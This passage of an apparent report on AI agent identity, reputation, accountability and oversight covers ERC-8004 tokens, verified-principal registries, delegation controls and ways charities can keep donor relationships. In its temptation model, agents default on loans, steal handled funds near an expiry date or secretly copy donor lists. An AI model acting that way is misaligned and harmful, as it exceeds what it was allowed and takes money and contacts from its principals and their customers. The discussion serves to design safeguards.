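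ERC-8004 also provides for independent validators to check an agent's work, for example by rerunning a task. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) notes that this part of the system was not yet meaningfully populated, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks.

### Reputation as collateral

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes giving agents much more independence. An agent would issue its own identity when it starts running, hold its own wallet, and pay for computing from what it earns. Since a new agent has no property to offer a lender, it could pledge its record of completed work. If it defaulted, the penalty would be damage to its reputation. Other parties could issue negative credentials, which are permanent records of misbehavior.

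A lender can't sell a defaulting borrower's reputation the way a mortgage lender can sell a house, so reputation is worth only as much as collateral as it would cost the borrower to replace. If an agent borrows $1,000 and can obtain an equally convincing record for $50, it can default and come out $950 ahead. Negative credentials don't help when the borrower can abandon them along with the old identity.

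A lender could try to seize and sell the agent's token, which ERC-8004 would allow. But the buyer would be presenting someone else's record as their own. A non-transferable identity avoids this deception but leaves the lender with nothing to sell. It is therefore hard to make reputation both good evidence about a borrower and an asset that a lender can sell.

Another approach limits losses without trying to calculate a trustworthy score. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that pays according to a public rating may risk an unlimited amount. It describes a network in which participants limit how much they entrust to one another. If honest participants extend a total of $50 to a group of accounts, the group's owner cannot raise that total by creating a thousand more accounts.

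Xu reports no measurements and acknowledges that liability is unresolved. Xu considers making a human sponsor responsible, requiring insurance, or making agents post deposits, and recommends relying on sponsors at first and gradually moving to the other two. Xu worries that sponsors who bear the losses will keep tight control of their agents. Such control is an advantage for a principal who wants to keep the relationships an agent builds.

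### Binding the identifier to a person or firm

Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and his colleagues have proposed a different kind of agent ID as part of a wider infrastructure for AI agents. The ID can point to a person or organization accountable for what the agent does, so a customer with a complaint knows whom to pursue. The agent can still have a name and a work history.

A company could register its agents by proving its identity to a registrar, much as it would to open a business bank account. The registrar would then issue identifiers for the agents. Each identifier could record the agent's current model and the date of the last change, so that customers knew which ratings applied to that model. When the company replaced an agent, it would keep its own record and start a new one for the replacement.

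| | The agent has its own identity (ERC-8004) | The identifier leads to a verified principal |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Anyone can create an identity, without a check | A registrar checks the person or company |
| Rating | Anyone except the owner and operators can post one | Customers with a contract or an invoice could post one |
| Transfer | The record goes to whoever buys the token | The principal keeps its record when it changes agents |
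| Revocation | Clients can withdraw ratings, but nobody removes the agent | The registrar could suspend an agent or all of a company's agents |
| Fake ratings | One person can open many accounts | One person needs many verified identities |
| Use so far | About 173,000 registrations, few with a declared service | No public ledger to count, but companies routinely run agents under their own names |

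The right-hand column partly describes how such a system could work, so the comparison is biased in its favor. Registrars make mistakes and can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A small seller may not be able to afford the checks, and a whistleblower or political campaigner may have good reasons for staying anonymous. A registrar that served a whole industry would have considerable power over which agents could work.

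The two designs can be combined. A verified company could hold an ERC-8004 token, and customers could ignore tokens without a verified owner. They probably wouldn't bother for a 25-cent caricature, but for software maintenance or a loan they would learn more from the owner's identity than from several hundred ratings.

Many commercial agents already work under a simple version of the second design. Walmart's suppliers know who will pay the invoice, and Lyzr's investors knew whose shares they were buying. A registry is most useful when neither side has heard of the other's principal.

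### How much freedom a good record should buy

A principal could give an agent more freedom as its record improves, with fewer checks on work similar to what it has shown it can do. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that trust in an agent should match its actual abilities, and that the right amount of supervision depends on the task. Their framework for handing tasks to AI agents and people includes both reputation and trust.

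Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls for actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or sending an email outside the organization, than for reversible ones, such as drafting the email. By that standard, most public-facing work needs the stricter controls. A fundraiser, for example, can't take back an appeal that a thousand donors have read.

The temptation model is another reason to limit the money an agent controls, even as the agent earns more freedom to do familiar work. In the example with a $5,000 name and a 90-cent dollar, the agent becomes dangerous once it handles more than $44,600 a month. A principal could let a reliable agent write to donors without approval but never let it control more than $40,000, however good its record became.

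### Disclosure, ownership and the developers' own rules

Most disclosure law concerns whether people know they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies from August 2, 2026. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

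These rules protect customers from trusting a person who doesn't exist, but a donor who learns that an AI wrote to her may still not know who keeps her address. X offers automated accounts a label that names the human-run account behind them. Followers can complain to that account, although the person who runs it may be anonymous.

AI agents can't own what they earn. Xu notes that they have no legal status of their own and that even an agent inside a company or trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries. Truth Terminal, for example, depends on the people who run the Truth Collective. A wallet that only the agent can open would make a court judgment harder to enforce, but it wouldn't make the agent the owner.

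A contract with the supplier can prevent some disputes over what an agent leaves behind. The principal needs the right to export messages and contact details, and to use the persona's name and instructions with another supplier's model. It should also check whether the supplier may train on its correspondence, as PawLogic plans to do with its agents' records, or use its contacts for other clients.

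Developers have also written rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to seek or hold on to power in ways its principals haven't authorized. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from pursuing aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating credentials and other resources.

An agent that follows these rules would not secretly copy a donor list for its own use. It could still build a huge audience if its principal asked for one, and neither company's rule can stop followers from becoming attached to the persona. The rules also leave whoever deploys the model a lot of room to decide what is authorized. Some iLands agents run on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They look for money because the platform makes them pay for their own computing, so it would be hard to call that unauthorized.

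Written rules and access controls work best together. A model trained not to hoard contacts may still make mistakes or follow a malicious instruction, but it can't take a contact list it has no permission to export. Access controls can't cover everything an agent learns in conversation, so its training matters there.

### What a principal can do in practice

The simplest measure is to open every account in the principal's name. The principal then keeps the password, the existing followers and a stronger legal claim in a dispute. Lyzr's investors, for example, dealt with the company throughout the time it was changing agents.

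The drawback is that a charity's official account may be duller than a persona that tells jokes. Suppose a named persona raises $5,000 per appeal and the charity keeps 70% of that after replacing the agent, as in the earlier example. An agent using the charity's own name raises only $4,500, but the charity keeps 95% of that after a replacement. The persona therefore brings in an extra $500 per appeal while it lasts, but after it is replaced the charity raises $3,500 per appeal instead of $4,275, which is $775 less. If the persona lasts for twelve appeals, it brings in an extra $6,000, and the charity loses that gain within eight appeals of the replacement.

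These figures are invented, but they suggest when a persona is worth the risk. A three-week campaign can use one freely because there may never be a replacement. A charity that relies on the same donors for decades has more reason to put its own name first. It can also do both by having a character write posts on an account that clearly belongs to the charity.

Shared contact records are cheaper and require less sacrifice. The agent saves each donor's address, past gifts and any promises in a database that the principal controls, and staff check the entries for accuracy. Without such a rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's handover in the AI Village included technical workarounds but apparently no donors. Good records would preserve the contacts, though a successor that knows a donor's history won't necessarily have the donor's trust.

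Sharing the records doesn't remove the agent's own copy. To reduce portability, the principal also has to keep contact details out of the agent's private memory or delete them when the agent is replaced. Conversations may become less personal if the agent has to look up the donor each time. A one-second delay hardly matters in email but could be awkward on the phone. Donors may also object to a detailed file on their lives, so the charity should record only what it needs.

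Letting people get to know a human before they need one protects more of their trust. The debt-collection experiment and Neuro-sama's partnership with Vedal both support this, though neither tested it directly.

The main expense is the employee's time. Spending fifteen minutes with each of 1,000 donors would take 250 hours, while calling only the 100 largest would take 25. A charity could start with those 100 and let the agent handle the rest. The charity would then depend more on the employee, who might take donors along to another job, so it should introduce two people to the donors it most needs to keep.

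A principal can also announce from the start that a persona will retire on a certain date. People may become less attached to a character they know is temporary, and they have time to meet its successor. But the principal gives up some of the loyalty that makes personal relationships profitable. A date alone may not prevent protests, since posts about GPT-4o peaked around its announced retirement.

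In the temptation model, an expiry date also encourages theft near the end. In the last month, an agent that handles $100,000 can earn another $6,000 honestly or steal $70,000, and it will soon lose its reputation either way, so even a patient controller would cheat. An anonymous agent with an expiry date is therefore a bad choice for work involving customers' money. An expiry date is much safer when a verified principal runs the account, because the principal still has to worry about its own reputation and the repayment after the persona has gone.
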